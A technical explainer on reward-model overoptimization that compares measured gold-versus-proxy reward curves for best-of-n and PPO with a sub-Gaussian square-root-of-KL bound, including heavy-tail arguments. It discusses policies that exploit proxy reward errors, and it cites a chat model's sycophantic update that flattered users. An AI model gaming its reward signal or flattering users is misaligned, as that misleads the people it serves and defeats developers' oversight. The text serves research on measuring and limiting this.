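# Reward overoptimization curves compared with the square-root-of-KL bound

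## Reward models, KL divergence and the question the comparison answers

Reward overoptimization occurs when a language model's scores from an automatic judge keep rising while the quality of its answers, after an early rise, gets worse. The judge is usually a reward model, a second neural network that developers train to predict which answers people prefer. Experimenters have plotted answer quality against how far a model has moved from its starting point and fitted formulas to the curves. Theorists have separately proved limits on how much an average score can change over a given distance. Both groups measure distance by the square root of a KL divergence, so we can compare the curves with the limits. The conclusions depend mostly on how often the judge makes very large mistakes.

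### How a reward model learns, and what it misses

A reward model learns from pairwise comparisons, in which an annotator sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. In *Lecture 2* of a course on reinforcement learning from human feedback, Lambert gives the example of a prompt that asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response names Rayleigh scattering and explains which wavelengths scatter more. The other is a vague answer about light and "the atmosphere and stuff".

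Developers typically take an existing language model and add a layer that outputs a single number, the score. To connect scores with choices they use the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which the probability of a preference depends only on the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% predicted probability of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the annotator's actual choice. The loss is 0.13 if the chosen response scores two points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss. Since only differences enter the formula, adding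 ten points to every score changes nothing, so comparing scores from two reward models requires fixing a common zero first.

The trained network is an imperfect proxy for human judgment. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained reward models on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. They attributed the models' imperfection to limited capacity and to the small number of comparisons, which came from a fairly narrow range of summaries. They also measured a bias toward longer summaries. Labellers made small edits to improve summaries, and some of these edits made the summary shorter. People preferred the shorter, improved version 76.4% of the time, while the largest reward model in that test, with 6.7 billion parameters, preferred it only 62.6% of the time.

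A bias of that size does little harm when the reward model only ranks ordinary summaries, but it matters much more when an optimizer searches for high-scoring ones.

### Two ways of optimizing against the score

The simpler method, best-of-n sampling, draws n responses from the reference policy, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing any weights. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for a model that produces outputs, and the reference policy is the language model before any optimization. Best-of-n can be surprisingly strong. OpenAI reports in a post on its mathematics that even best-of-4 significantly boosted human preferences for WebGPT, its web-browsing question-answering model.

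In reinforcement learning, the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The usual algorithm in this literature is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits each update so that the new policy stays near the previous one. Many small updates can still move the policy far from the reference policy, so developers often subtract a penalty for this drift from the reward. Stiennon and colleagues used such a penalty to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its outputs close to the text on which the reward model had trained.

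### KL divergence and its square root

The standard measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Write P(y) for the probability that the optimized policy gives to a response y, and Q(y) for its probability under the reference policy. Then

K = sum over all y of P(y) × log(P(y) / Q(y))

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For a whole set of prompts, one averages K over the prompts.

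Suppose that 10% of the reference policy's responses to some prompt open with flattery. Optimization raises that share to 50% without changing the relative probabilities among the flattering responses or among the others. Then K = 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9), or 0.51 nats. If every response ends up flattering, K is log 10, or 2.3 nats, by a rule in the OpenAI post that keeping only the responses in some subset makes K equal to minus the logarithm of that subset's original probability.

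Best-of-n keeps roughly the top 1/n of responses, so K should be near log n. For continuous scores without ties, the exact value is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples per prompt, so people who want a much larger K use reinforcement learning.

Curves plotted against K are useful within one method but misleading for comparing PPO with best-of-n. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the main experimental work on the subject, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that PPO uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain. They also pointed out that a policy can drift in ways that raise K without affecting reward.

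These curves usually have d, the square root of K, on the horizontal axis because reward plotted against d is roughly a straight line close to the reference policy. In the flattery example, suppose flattering responses score one point higher than the rest. Increasing their share from 10% to 11% raises the average score by 0.01 and the KL by 0.00054 nats. Increasing it from 10% to 12% raises the score by 0.02 and the KL by 0.0021 nats. Doubling the gain therefore requires about four times the KL, which is about twice the d.

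Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) gave the general version of this argument in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. KL divergence is zero at the reference policy and cannot be negative, so for small changes to the policy it grows with the square of the change. Average reward grows in direct proportion to the change, because nobody has yet optimized the starting model for reward and there is no reason to expect it to be at a maximum. Reward should therefore be linear in the square root of KL for small changes. In their own training runs, they saw roughly straight lines even when the changes were well beyond small. One of their "bolder guesses" was that the line might be an upper bound on reward at a given KL.

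### Proxy error, the proxy-gold gap and overoptimization

Measuring how optimization affects quality requires a second score that is treated as the truth. Human labels are expensive, so experimenters usually use the output of a large, fixed reward model instead. This output is the gold reward, V. The proxy reward, U, is the score from the learned model that the optimizer uses. The proxy error is X = U − V, with both scores on the same scale and centred so that each averages zero under the reference policy.

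Gao and colleagues give an example of the error, the proxy score minus the gold score, on a single riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? With n = 10, a small proxy model picks "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The error is −0.25, so the proxy undervalues the right answer. With n = 100, it picks a muddled sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34, and the error rises to +1.23. With n = 30,000, it picks a pothole, which is a defensible answer, and the error falls to 0.40. The error on a single prompt changes unevenly like this as n grows, and smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

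The average of X under the optimized policy is the proxy-gold gap, which on a graph is the vertical distance between the proxy and gold curves. Some gap is almost inevitable, because selecting for high proxy reward favours both good responses and overrated ones. Gold reward can still rise while the gap widens. If the proxy reward rises by 0.5 and the gap widens by 0.2, gold reward rises by 0.3. Overoptimization is the regime in which gold reward falls as proxy reward rises, and it begins where the gap starts to widen faster than the proxy reward rises.

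The pattern also appears when humans, rather than a synthetic judge, evaluate the outputs. Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies with weaker and stronger penalties for drift and asked human labellers to compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimization produced better summaries. Under heavier optimization, human preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions and eventually became anti-correlated with them.

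This differs from ordinary overfitting, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 9* of the same course. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model may score well even on new prompts, but its score no longer reflects what people want. Lambert's real-world example is OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the model validate nearly anything a user said. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The new version did well on offline benchmarks and testers preferred it in live comparisons, but no pre-release evaluation tracked sycophancy, so OpenAI had nothing like a gold curve to consult. The company released the update on April 25 and withdrew it three days later.

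### Light and heavy tails

For a given K, the maximum gap depends on rare, badly overrated responses. If responses with enormous errors are not too improbable, an optimizer can raise the average error a great deal by making them slightly more common. How probable they are depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how fast the probability of an error above x shrinks as x grows.

The table compares three textbook distributions: a normal with standard deviation 1, an exponential with mean 1, and a power law in which the probability of exceeding x is 1/x³ for x above 1.

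| Chance of exceeding | Normal | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 7 | 1 in 8 |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 64 |
| 8 | 1 in 1.6 quadrillion | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 512 |
| 16 | about 1 in 10⁵⁷ | 1 in 8.9 million | 1 in 4,096 |

Up to 4, the exponential and the power law are so close that they would be hard to tell apart with a few hundred samples. At 16, they differ by a factor of about two thousand.

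A tail is called sub-Gaussian if it is no heavier than a normal distribution's. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) defines a heavy tail as one that shrinks more slowly than every exponential, as a power law does. An exponential tail is heavier than a normal one but still light by this definition. Strictly speaking, a reward model with a finite context window has no heavy tail, because it accepts only finitely many inputs and its scores therefore have a maximum. In practice, the term covers scores that follow a heavy-tailed distribution out to very large values.

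Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL limit gives no protection against a heavy tail. In their construction, making responses with an error above 1,000 appear one time in a thousand, while leaving everything else in proportion, raises the average error by at least about 1. Under the power law, such responses started at one in a billion, and the change produces a KL divergence of 0.013 nats. The divergence is about 1 nat under the exponential distribution and about 500 under the normal. Moving the threshold to a million and the frequency to one in a million still raises the average error by at least about 1, but the power-law divergence falls to 0.00003 nats. The exponential divergence stays near 1 nat, and the normal divergence rises to about half a million.

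### Agreement, conflict or no contact

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, confirmed the ceiling that Bai and colleagues had guessed at, under one condition. If reward under the reference policy is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, average reward can rise by at most σ√2 × d. No training algorithm can exceed this ceiling, because it depends only on the tails. The same inequality applies to any score on a response, including the proxy error, so if errors are sub-Gaussian, the proxy-gold gap cannot cross a straight line in d. The comparison tests whether experimental curves, plotted against the same d, stay within that limit.

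The measured curves and the bound may agree, with the gap staying under a line whose slope matches the errors found by sampling the reference policy. If the gap rises above that line, they conflict, and the upper tail of the error must be heavier than the assumed σ allows. They may also not be directly comparable, because the best-tested formulas describe gold reward, the bound concerns average error, and Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores needed to convert one to the other. Since the bound is only an upper limit, a gap far below it could come from light-tailed errors or from heavy-tailed ones that the optimizer has not found.

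The answer matters in practice because, according to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the consensus recipe is to hold a policy within a fixed KL budget of the reference policy. Aouad and colleagues also expect long-running agents to make overoptimization worse. If the gap between proxy and gold reward grows no faster than d, the budget caps it. With σ = 0.5, a budget of 2 nats limits the gap to 1 point, and four times the budget only doubles the limit. Any working optimizer keeps average proxy reward above zero, so gold reward cannot fall below its starting level by more than the same amount. With heavy-tailed errors, the budget guarantees neither limit.

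The first step is to measure gold and proxy reward at many values of K and fit curves to the measurements. The second is to derive the square-root bound and state its assumptions. Only then can one compare the curves with the bound and infer something about the tails of the error. Extrapolation to unmeasured values of K has to come last, because the fitted curves and the inference about tails both depend on data from the measured range.

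## Measuring gold reward and fitting the curves

### The gold model and the proxies

Measuring quality at many values of K takes many judgments, because neighbouring points differ only slightly. Gao and colleagues obtained these judgments from a gold model with 6 billion parameters, from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, a 2022 instruction-following model. The reference policy is a GPT-3 model that they fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations. It has 1.2 billion parameters in most of the experiments.

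To make training data, they had the policy write two responses to the same prompt, scored both with the gold model and always labeled the higher-scoring one as preferred. They generated 100,000 comparisons this way, set aside 10% for validation and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They excluded two even smaller proxies because these did little better than chance and did not fit the trend.

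Gao and colleagues then optimized against each proxy, using best-of-n and PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. Most of the PPO runs had no penalty for drifting from the reference policy. In a separate test, adding a penalty raised the proxy reward reached at a given K but brought no measurable gain in gold reward, so the gap between the two widened. The penalty's effect on gold reward resembled that of stopping training early. They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the PPO settings, which they mostly left at their defaults.

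A synthetic gold model can hide some overoptimization because it shares an architecture with the proxies, and a mistake that both make never appears as proxy error. In the 2023 conference version of the paper, Gao and colleagues say the method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization. They expect the underestimate to grow as the proxy approaches the gold model in size, and their largest proxy is half the size of the gold model.

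### Putting both scores on one scale

Subtracting one curve from the other requires both to have the same zero and unit. Centring both scores on the reference policy gives them the same zero. Gao and colleagues also divided the gold scores by their standard deviation, a step they later considered unnecessary but kept.

The unit is harder because of how Gao and colleagues labelled the comparisons. If two responses have gold scores 0.6 apart, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the better one a 65% chance of winning, but the training data recorded a certain win, as it did for two responses five points apart. A proxy that ranked every pair correctly could keep lowering its loss by stretching its scores, so their final spread is a poor guide to the gold model's units. Sampling labels from the gold model's probabilities would have avoided the problem, but the results were noisier when they tried it.

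They corrected the spread afterwards by multiplying each proxy's scores by a constant, chosen to bring that proxy's predicted probabilities as close as possible to the gold model's on a validation set. This recalibration cannot affect best-of-n, because multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change their ranking. They thought it very unlikely to matter for PPO either, because their optimizer adjusts for the scale of the loss.

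The constant also has no effect on the gold curve, but it can greatly change the gap. Suppose gold reward follows a standard normal distribution across responses, and the proxy equals gold reward plus independent normal noise of the same variance. Best-of-1,000 then selects responses with an average proxy reward of 4.58 and an average gold reward of 2.29, a gap of 2.29. If we halve all the proxy scores, the selected responses stay the same, but the gap becomes zero at every n.

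In this example, halving is the least-squares choice, which makes the proxy the best linear predictor of gold reward. Matching probabilities, as Gao and colleagues did, would give a slightly smaller constant of about 0.42, an average proxy reward of 1.93, and a gap of −0.37. The measured gap depends on the calibration method as well as on the proxy's mistakes, so small gaps deserve little weight.

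Gao and colleagues do not say whether they recalibrated against the gold scores from before or after they divided them by the standard deviation. If they used the earlier scores and did not divide the proxy scores by the same number, the two curves are in different units, unless the standard deviation was close to 1.

### Estimating reward at every n

The simplest way to measure the gold reward of best-of-n is to run it many times and average the results. At n = 1,000, each run uses 1,000 responses to produce one observation, and this method doesn't reuse them for any other n.

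Gao and colleagues instead used an estimator from an appendix to *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI's paper on its web-browsing model. For each prompt, one draws N responses once and sorts them by proxy reward from worst to best. One then considers every possible subset of n responses. The response of rank i wins a subset when the other n − 1 members all rank below it, so its share of the wins is

weight of rank i = C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

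where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The average gold reward with these weights is an unbiased estimate of what best-of-n would achieve. The same weights on the proxy scores give the proxy curve.

Take four responses whose gold scores, in order of rising proxy reward, are 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.3.

| n | Weights, from lowest to highest proxy reward | Estimated gold reward |
|---|---|---|
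| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.425 |
| 2 | 0, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 0.517 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 0.450 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.300 |

Four responses are enough to produce a small overoptimization curve. The response with the highest proxy score is mediocre, so the estimate rises at n = 2 and then falls below its starting level.

Every point on such a curve reuses the same responses, so the errors at neighbouring values of n are correlated. This accounts for some of the smoothness of the published curves, and it makes a close fit weaker evidence than it would be with independent measurements. The estimate is least certain at the right-hand end, where n equals N and only one response per prompt counts, so its precision there depends on averaging over many prompts.

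*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), which treats the proxy-gold gap as an economic rent, uses this estimator with the same weights on 256 responses per prompt.

In *WebGPT*, the second score came from a reward model trained on a separate part of the human comparisons. Its estimates predicted human preferences well up to n = 64. The researchers expected these estimates to become too optimistic for large enough n, because selecting hard against one reward model would eventually exploit the other too. The gold model of Gao and colleagues avoids this problem only because they define its scores as the true reward.

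### The KL formula for best-of-n

For PPO, experimenters can estimate K by sampling responses from the optimized policy and averaging the log ratio of their probabilities under the optimized and reference policies. This doesn't work for best-of-n, because the probability of returning a response depends on how it ranks against everything else the reference policy might write. Gao and colleagues therefore used the formula log n − (n − 1)/n. Stiennon and colleagues had already used it to calculate a K of 1.2 nats for their best-of-8 policy and 5.2 nats for their best-of-512 policy.

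Mroueh derives the formula by turning rewards into exponential random variables. Let F be the fraction of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than a given response. If scores are continuous, F is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and x = −log(1 − F) has an exponential distribution with density e^(−x). Since x increases with reward, best-of-n amounts to taking the largest of n independent exponentials. The transformation is also reversible, so it leaves KL divergence unchanged.

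The chance that all n exponentials fall below x is (1 − e^(−x))^n. Differentiating gives the density of the largest one:

n (1 − e^(−x))^(n−1) e^(−x)

Dividing by the reference density e^(−x) leaves the ratio n(1 − e^(−x))^(n−1). K is the average logarithm of this ratio under the density of the largest. With u = 1 − e^(−x), the integral becomes

K = ∫ n u^(n−1) × [log n + (n − 1) log u] du, for u from 0 to 1

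Since n u^(n−1) integrates to 1, the first term contributes log n. Integration by parts shows that the average of log u is −1/n, so the second term contributes −(n − 1)/n. Therefore

K = log n − (n − 1)/n

| n | K in nats | d |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

Increasing the number of samples from 1,000 to 60,000 extends the horizontal axis by only 0.73. Best-of-n also has no points between d = 0 and d = 0.44, so the slope at the origin is always an extrapolation.

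### Why the formula is only an upper bound

Language models choose among finitely many responses rather than a continuum, and some of these responses can be quite common. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that the true K is at most log n − (n − 1)/n and can be far below it.

The counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one with reward 0 and the other with reward 1. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all n samples are bad, which has probability 1/2^n. For n = 10, the true K is 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 1.40. For n = 1,000, the formula gives 5.91, but the true K is still 0.69 because a policy that always chooses the better output is only log 2 away from the reference.

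For the general proof, line up all responses from lowest to highest reward along the interval from 0 to 1, and give each a segment as long as its probability under the reference policy. A response whose segment runs from a to b has reference probability b − a. Best-of-n selects it with probability b^n − a^n, since that is the chance that the largest of n uniform draws lands in the segment. Its contribution to the true K is

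(b^n − a^n) × log[(b^n − a^n) / (b − a)]

The formula instead adds up, over the same segment, the integral

∫ n v^(n−1) log(n v^(n−1)) dv, for v from a to b

The integral is never the smaller of the two, because it exceeds the other by b^n − a^n times a KL divergence, which cannot be negative. This divergence is between the distribution of the winning draw within the segment and a uniform distribution over the segment. Summing the integrals over all segments gives the integral from 0 to 1, which is log n − (n − 1)/n. The formula therefore counts a shift toward the upper end of each segment as drift, although every point in a segment stands for the same response.

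Mroueh also obtains the inequality from the exponential argument. When scores have jumps, the map from x back to rewards is no longer reversible, and an irreversible map can lower KL divergence but not raise it. The inequality also covers reward models that give several responses the same score.

Beirami and colleagues show that the overstatement is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two independent samples are identical. At n = 1,000, it stays below 0.01 nats if fewer than one pair in 200 million is identical. Long answers meet this condition easily. Even if every word of a 50-word answer had probability one half, the whole answer would appear about once in 10¹⁵ samples.

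The formula can be loose for short factual answers, even at small n. With Google's Gemma 9B and the prompt "What is the capital of France?", this was already the case at n of about 20. That test used the response's own likelihood as the reward, which favours the most common answer and so makes the discrepancy large, but a reward for brevity gave similar results. Once n far exceeds the inverse of the top response's probability, the policy barely changes as n increases, while the formula's value continues to grow like log n.

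Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that uses the probability of the selected response. The estimate stays close to the old formula when that probability is much smaller than 1/n, and levels off at minus the logarithm of the probability when it is much larger. They conjecture that, on average, the estimate still never falls below the true K, and tens of thousands of random numerical trials support this.

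Since the true K is smaller than the formula's value, every best-of-n point belongs somewhat further left than Gao and colleagues plotted it. If the true value at n = 1,000 were 5.4 nats instead of 5.9, for example, d would be 2.32 instead of 2.43. The peak would come earlier, and gold reward at a given d would be higher than the plot shows, which is why Beirami and colleagues call the published reward curves conservative. The same error understates the proxy-gold gap per unit of d, so a curve that seems to lie well below a straight-line limit is closer to it than it appears. Newer work such as *Rent-Seeking Language Models* gives the formula only as an upper limit on K.

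### The fitted curves and their peaks

With both axes in place, Gao and colleagues found that two formulas described average gold reward R well. For best-of-n,

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning,

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

They chose both formulas by trying candidates on their whole collection of curves, rather than deriving them from theory. But they settled on the best-of-n formula before collecting any data beyond n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

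The coefficients mean different things in the two formulas, so the α values for the two methods aren't comparable. For best-of-n, α is the slope at the origin and β measures how quickly the curve bends down. For reinforcement learning, α is the gold reward at d = 1, where the logarithm is zero.

Each curve peaks where its derivative is zero. For best-of-n, the derivative is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the derivative is α − β log d − β, so the peak is where log d = α/β − 1. At that distance the bracketed term, α − β log d, equals β, so the height is βd.

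| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β exp(α/β − 1) |
| d where gold reward is back at its starting level | α/β | exp(α/β) |

Gao and colleagues published the coefficients only as plots, so the values here are illustrative. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n reaches its peak gold reward of 1.25 at d = 2.5 (a KL divergence of 6.25 nats), which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. Gold reward returns to its starting level at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion samples per prompt. Best-of-n experiments can therefore rarely show more than the peak and the beginning of the decline.

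For reinforcement learning with α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, gold reward peaks at 0.90 when d = 4.5, or 20 nats. It falls back to its starting level at d = 12.2, or 148 nats. In this formula, gold reward always returns to its starting level at e times the peak distance, compared with twice the peak distance in the best-of-n formula.

The exponential makes the reinforcement-learning peak much harder to estimate precisely. A 10% increase in α/β moves a best-of-n peak 10% further out in d, or 21% in K, but it moves the peak in the reinforcement-learning example 28% further out in d, or 65% in K. A fit can therefore match the measured points closely and still leave the best stopping point quite uncertain, especially if training ended before gold reward began to fall.

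The caption to the paper's plot of predicted maximum best-of-n gold scores mistakenly gives the formula for the maximum as α/(2β), and the conference version repeats the error. The maximum is α²/(4β), and it occurs at a distance of α/(2β). In the example above, the caption's formula would give a maximum of 2.5, twice the correct value.

### How the coefficients change with model and data size

Gao and colleagues varied the size of the proxy while keeping the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training set at 90,000 comparisons. Both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly and approximately logarithmically, so each tenfold increase in proxy size shifted a coefficient by about the same amount. For reinforcement learning, α barely depended on proxy size, so they could use a single value for all the proxies, which left a clean trend in β alone.

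β fell as proxies grew, for both methods. With a fixed α, even a modest fall has a large effect on the reinforcement-learning peak. If β drops from 0.2 to 0.15 in the earlier example, the peak moves from 20 nats to 106, and its height rises from 0.90 to 1.55. Larger proxies can thus tolerate far more optimization, provided that the formula holds that far out.

To measure the effect of data, Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons, using a 12-million-parameter proxy in the main experiment. More data gave higher gold reward and less overoptimization, but α and β varied less regularly with the amount of data than with proxy size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size learned almost nothing. Above that, they all improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

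A small training set also means few training steps, which could have explained the threshold. To check, Gao and colleagues trained some proxies for four passes over 2,000 comparisons and others for one pass over 8,000, so that both groups took the same number of steps. A proxy that guesses at random has a validation loss of log 2, or 0.693. The average loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes, and 0.655 after one pass over 8,000. Repeating the data made no difference to gold reward either, so the proxies needed new comparisons rather than more steps.

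Larger proxies did not need substantially less data to cross the threshold. Gao and colleagues note that this contradicts other findings inside OpenAI and may be an artefact of their setup. They also found only weak evidence for their suspicion that two proxies with the same validation loss would withstand optimization equally well, whatever their mix of size and data. Such a relationship would have been useful because validation loss is much easier to measure than a whole curve.

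Gao and colleagues compared a 6-billion-parameter policy with the 1.2-billion-parameter one, optimizing both against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started at a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization. Gold reward peaked at almost the same K for both policies, so the larger one did not exploit the proxy noticeably sooner. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same. A 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results. With only two policy sizes, however, the experiment could easily have missed a gradual trend.

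### Rejected formulas and the unfitted proxy curves

The slope of the reinforcement-learning formula grows without limit as d approaches zero, because −log d does. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the average gain per unit of d is 0.5 at d = 1 but 1.42 at d = 0.01. Bai and colleagues' argument about small changes implies a finite slope at the origin, and Gao and colleagues concede that their formula probably fails there. Any straight line through the origin, however steep, will lie below the fitted curve at small enough d, so a crossing in that region is not evidence about the reward model.

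They tried to repair the defect with

R(d) = d(α − β log(1 + d))

which has slope α at the origin. It extrapolated substantially worse to larger K. Replacing the 1 with a fitted constant would have introduced a third parameter, and so did their other candidate, a power law:

R(d) = d(α − βd^γ)

This family includes the best-of-n formula, with γ = 1. On the reinforcement-learning data, however, the best fits had small values of γ, for which the power law is almost the same as the logarithmic formula, because d^γ is then close to 1 + γ log d and the bracket becomes (α − β) − βγ log d. The power law still has a finite slope at d = 0, but the curve approaches that slope only at values of d far too small to measure. With γ = 0.05, for example, d^γ does not fall to 0.1 until d reaches 10⁻²⁰. Gao and colleagues kept the logarithm, which fits about as well with one fewer parameter.

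The defect also affects a prediction that they derive from the formula. In practice, developers often collect fresh preference data during training and replace the proxy several times. Suppose that k proxies in turn each guide the policy over a distance d/k, that α and β stay the same, and that the distances add up. Total gold reward is then k times R(d/k), or

d(α − β log d + β log k)

Replacing the proxy adds βd log k to the gold reward. At a fixed total distance, this term grows without limit as k increases, because each round restarts at the steep beginning of the curve. Under the same assumptions, the best-of-n formula gives d(α − βd/k), which cannot exceed αd. Gao and colleagues say their result can hold only up to some maximum k, and that further research is needed to find the distance below which the formula breaks down.

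Gao and colleagues had less success fitting the proxy curves. A straight line in d looked right for best-of-n but predicted poorly, because the measured curve is slightly concave. Fitting the gold formulas to proxy reward gave much smaller values of β for best-of-n, as expected for curves that keep rising. When extended to larger K, these fits gave predictions that were systematically too low for both methods. After an early bend, proxy reward seems to grow roughly linearly in d, and neither formula can produce that shape.

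Of the two terms in the proxy-gold gap, only the gold reward therefore has a tested formula as a function of d. Any error in the proxy fit carries over in full to the gap. If the true proxy reward is 3 and the true gold reward is 1, a proxy fit that is 10% too low makes the gap 1.7 instead of 2, an error of 15%. Subtracting the measured points directly avoids this error, but it gives the gap only at distances where someone has run the experiment.

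## Deriving what sub-Gaussian tails allow

The theoretical limit on the gap follows from an inequality about KL divergence and the assumption that the tails are sub-Gaussian. It applies at every distance, including distances that no experiment has reached.

### From the Donsker–Varadhan inequality to a square root

Take a single prompt for now. Let P be the optimized policy, Q the reference policy and f any score for which the average of exp(f) under Q is finite. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality, a standard result in probability theory, is

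average of f under P ≤ K + log(average of exp(f) under Q)

The proof uses exponential tilting. Multiply each probability Q(y) by exp(f(y)), then divide by Z, the average of exp(f) under Q, so that the new probabilities sum to 1. The KL divergence of P from this tilted policy works out to

K − (average of f under P) + log Z

A KL divergence cannot be negative, so moving the middle term to the other side gives the inequality. If P is the tilted policy, the divergence is zero and the two sides are equal.

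Now let f = t(X − mean of X), where X is any score, the mean is its average under Q, and t is a positive number. The logarithm on the right becomes the log-moment-generating function of X,

ψ(t) = log of the average of exp(t(X − mean of X)) under Q

which grows faster in t when X has a heavier upper tail. Write "shift" for the average of X under P minus its average under Q. Then t × shift ≤ K + ψ(t), or

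shift ≤ (K + ψ(t)) / t

This holds for every positive t, so we can pick the t that makes the right-hand side smallest. A score is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if ψ(t) ≤ σ²t²/2 for all t, positive or negative. A normal distribution with standard deviation σ meets this condition with equality. Substituting it gives

shift ≤ K/t + σ²t/2

The derivative of the right-hand side is −K/t² + σ²/2, which is zero at t = √(2K)/σ. Both terms then equal σ√(K/2), so

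shift ≤ σ√(2K) = σ√2 × d

With σ = 1 and K = 2, for example, the best choice is t = 2, which gives a limit of 1 + 1 = 2. Choosing t = 1 or t = 4 gives a valid but weaker limit of 2.5. Applying the same argument to −X shows that the average also cannot fall by more than σ√2 × d.

The constant in the bound cannot be improved, because a normal score reaches the bound exactly. Tilting the score by t raises its mean by σ²t and gives a KL divergence of K = σ²t²/2, so the shift is σ√(2K). For tilted policies in general, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) replaces the upper limit with an exact formula for the gain, which doesn't require sub-Gaussian tails. Under such a policy, log(P/Q) is t times the score minus a constant. Subtracting its average under Q from its average under P shows that the gain is the sum of the KL divergences between P and Q in both directions, divided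 by t. Best-of-n and PPO only approximate tilting, so the inequality is still needed for them.

### From selection bias to alignment

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, derived the square-root limit for a problem in statistics. When an analyst computes many estimates from one dataset and reports the one that looks most interesting, the reported number is too high on average. In one of their examples, a data scientist correlates the activity of 2,000 genes with weight loss and reports the strongest correlation.

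*Controlling Bias in Adaptive Data Analysis Using Information Theory*, a 2016 statistics conference paper, proves that if each estimate has sub-Gaussian noise with parameter σ, the bias of the chosen estimate is at most σ√(2I). Here I is the mutual information between the choice of estimate and the noise in the estimates, which measures how strongly the choice depends on the noise. If an analyst picks a gene before seeing the data, I = 0 and there is no bias. If the analyst chooses among 2,000 genes after seeing the data, I is at most log 2,000, or 7.6 nats, so the bias is at most 3.9σ. Aouad and colleagues trace the square-root dependence in alignment back to this result.

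Best-of-n has the same structure, with responses in place of genes. The mutual information is log n, while K is smaller by (n − 1)/n, because K counts only how the distribution of the chosen response changes and ignores which of the n draws supplied it. Mroueh stated the limit for policies directly in terms of K. For reinforcement learning with a KL budget, the average reward gain is at most σ√2 times the square root of the budget. For best-of-n, it lies between zero and

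σ√(2(log n − (n − 1)/n))

Where this formula overstates K, as it can for short answers, the ceiling remains valid but is higher than it needs to be.

A large K allows a large shift but doesn't guarantee one. Russo and Zou illustrate this with an analyst who uses one estimate purely as a random number to decide which of the others to report. The mutual information can be as high as log(m − 1) for m estimates, yet the bias is zero if the estimates are independent. Similarly, a language model that changes its punctuation at random, in ways that don't affect any score, increases KL without improving its score.

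### How close best-of-n comes to the ceiling

A standard normal score has σ = 1, so its ceiling is √(2K). The average best-of-n score is the expected maximum of n independent standard normal draws, which has no simple formula. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists it as 1.5388 for n = 10 and 2.5076 for n = 100. Values for larger n come from numerical integration.

| n | K in nats | Average best-of-n score | Ceiling | Share of ceiling |
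|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 1.67 | 92% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 | 94% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 4.27 | 4.47 | 95% |

Best-of-n is therefore close to optimal for a normal score at any n that people use. The older textbook upper bound, √(2 log n), is much looser at small n, and equals 2.15 at n = 10.

The curve is also nearly straight when plotted against d. The gain per unit of d rises only from 1.28 at n = 2 to 1.35 at n = 60,000, compared with 1.41 for the ceiling. If a proxy curve bends noticeably over this range, either the score is not normal or best-of-n does not select on it directly.

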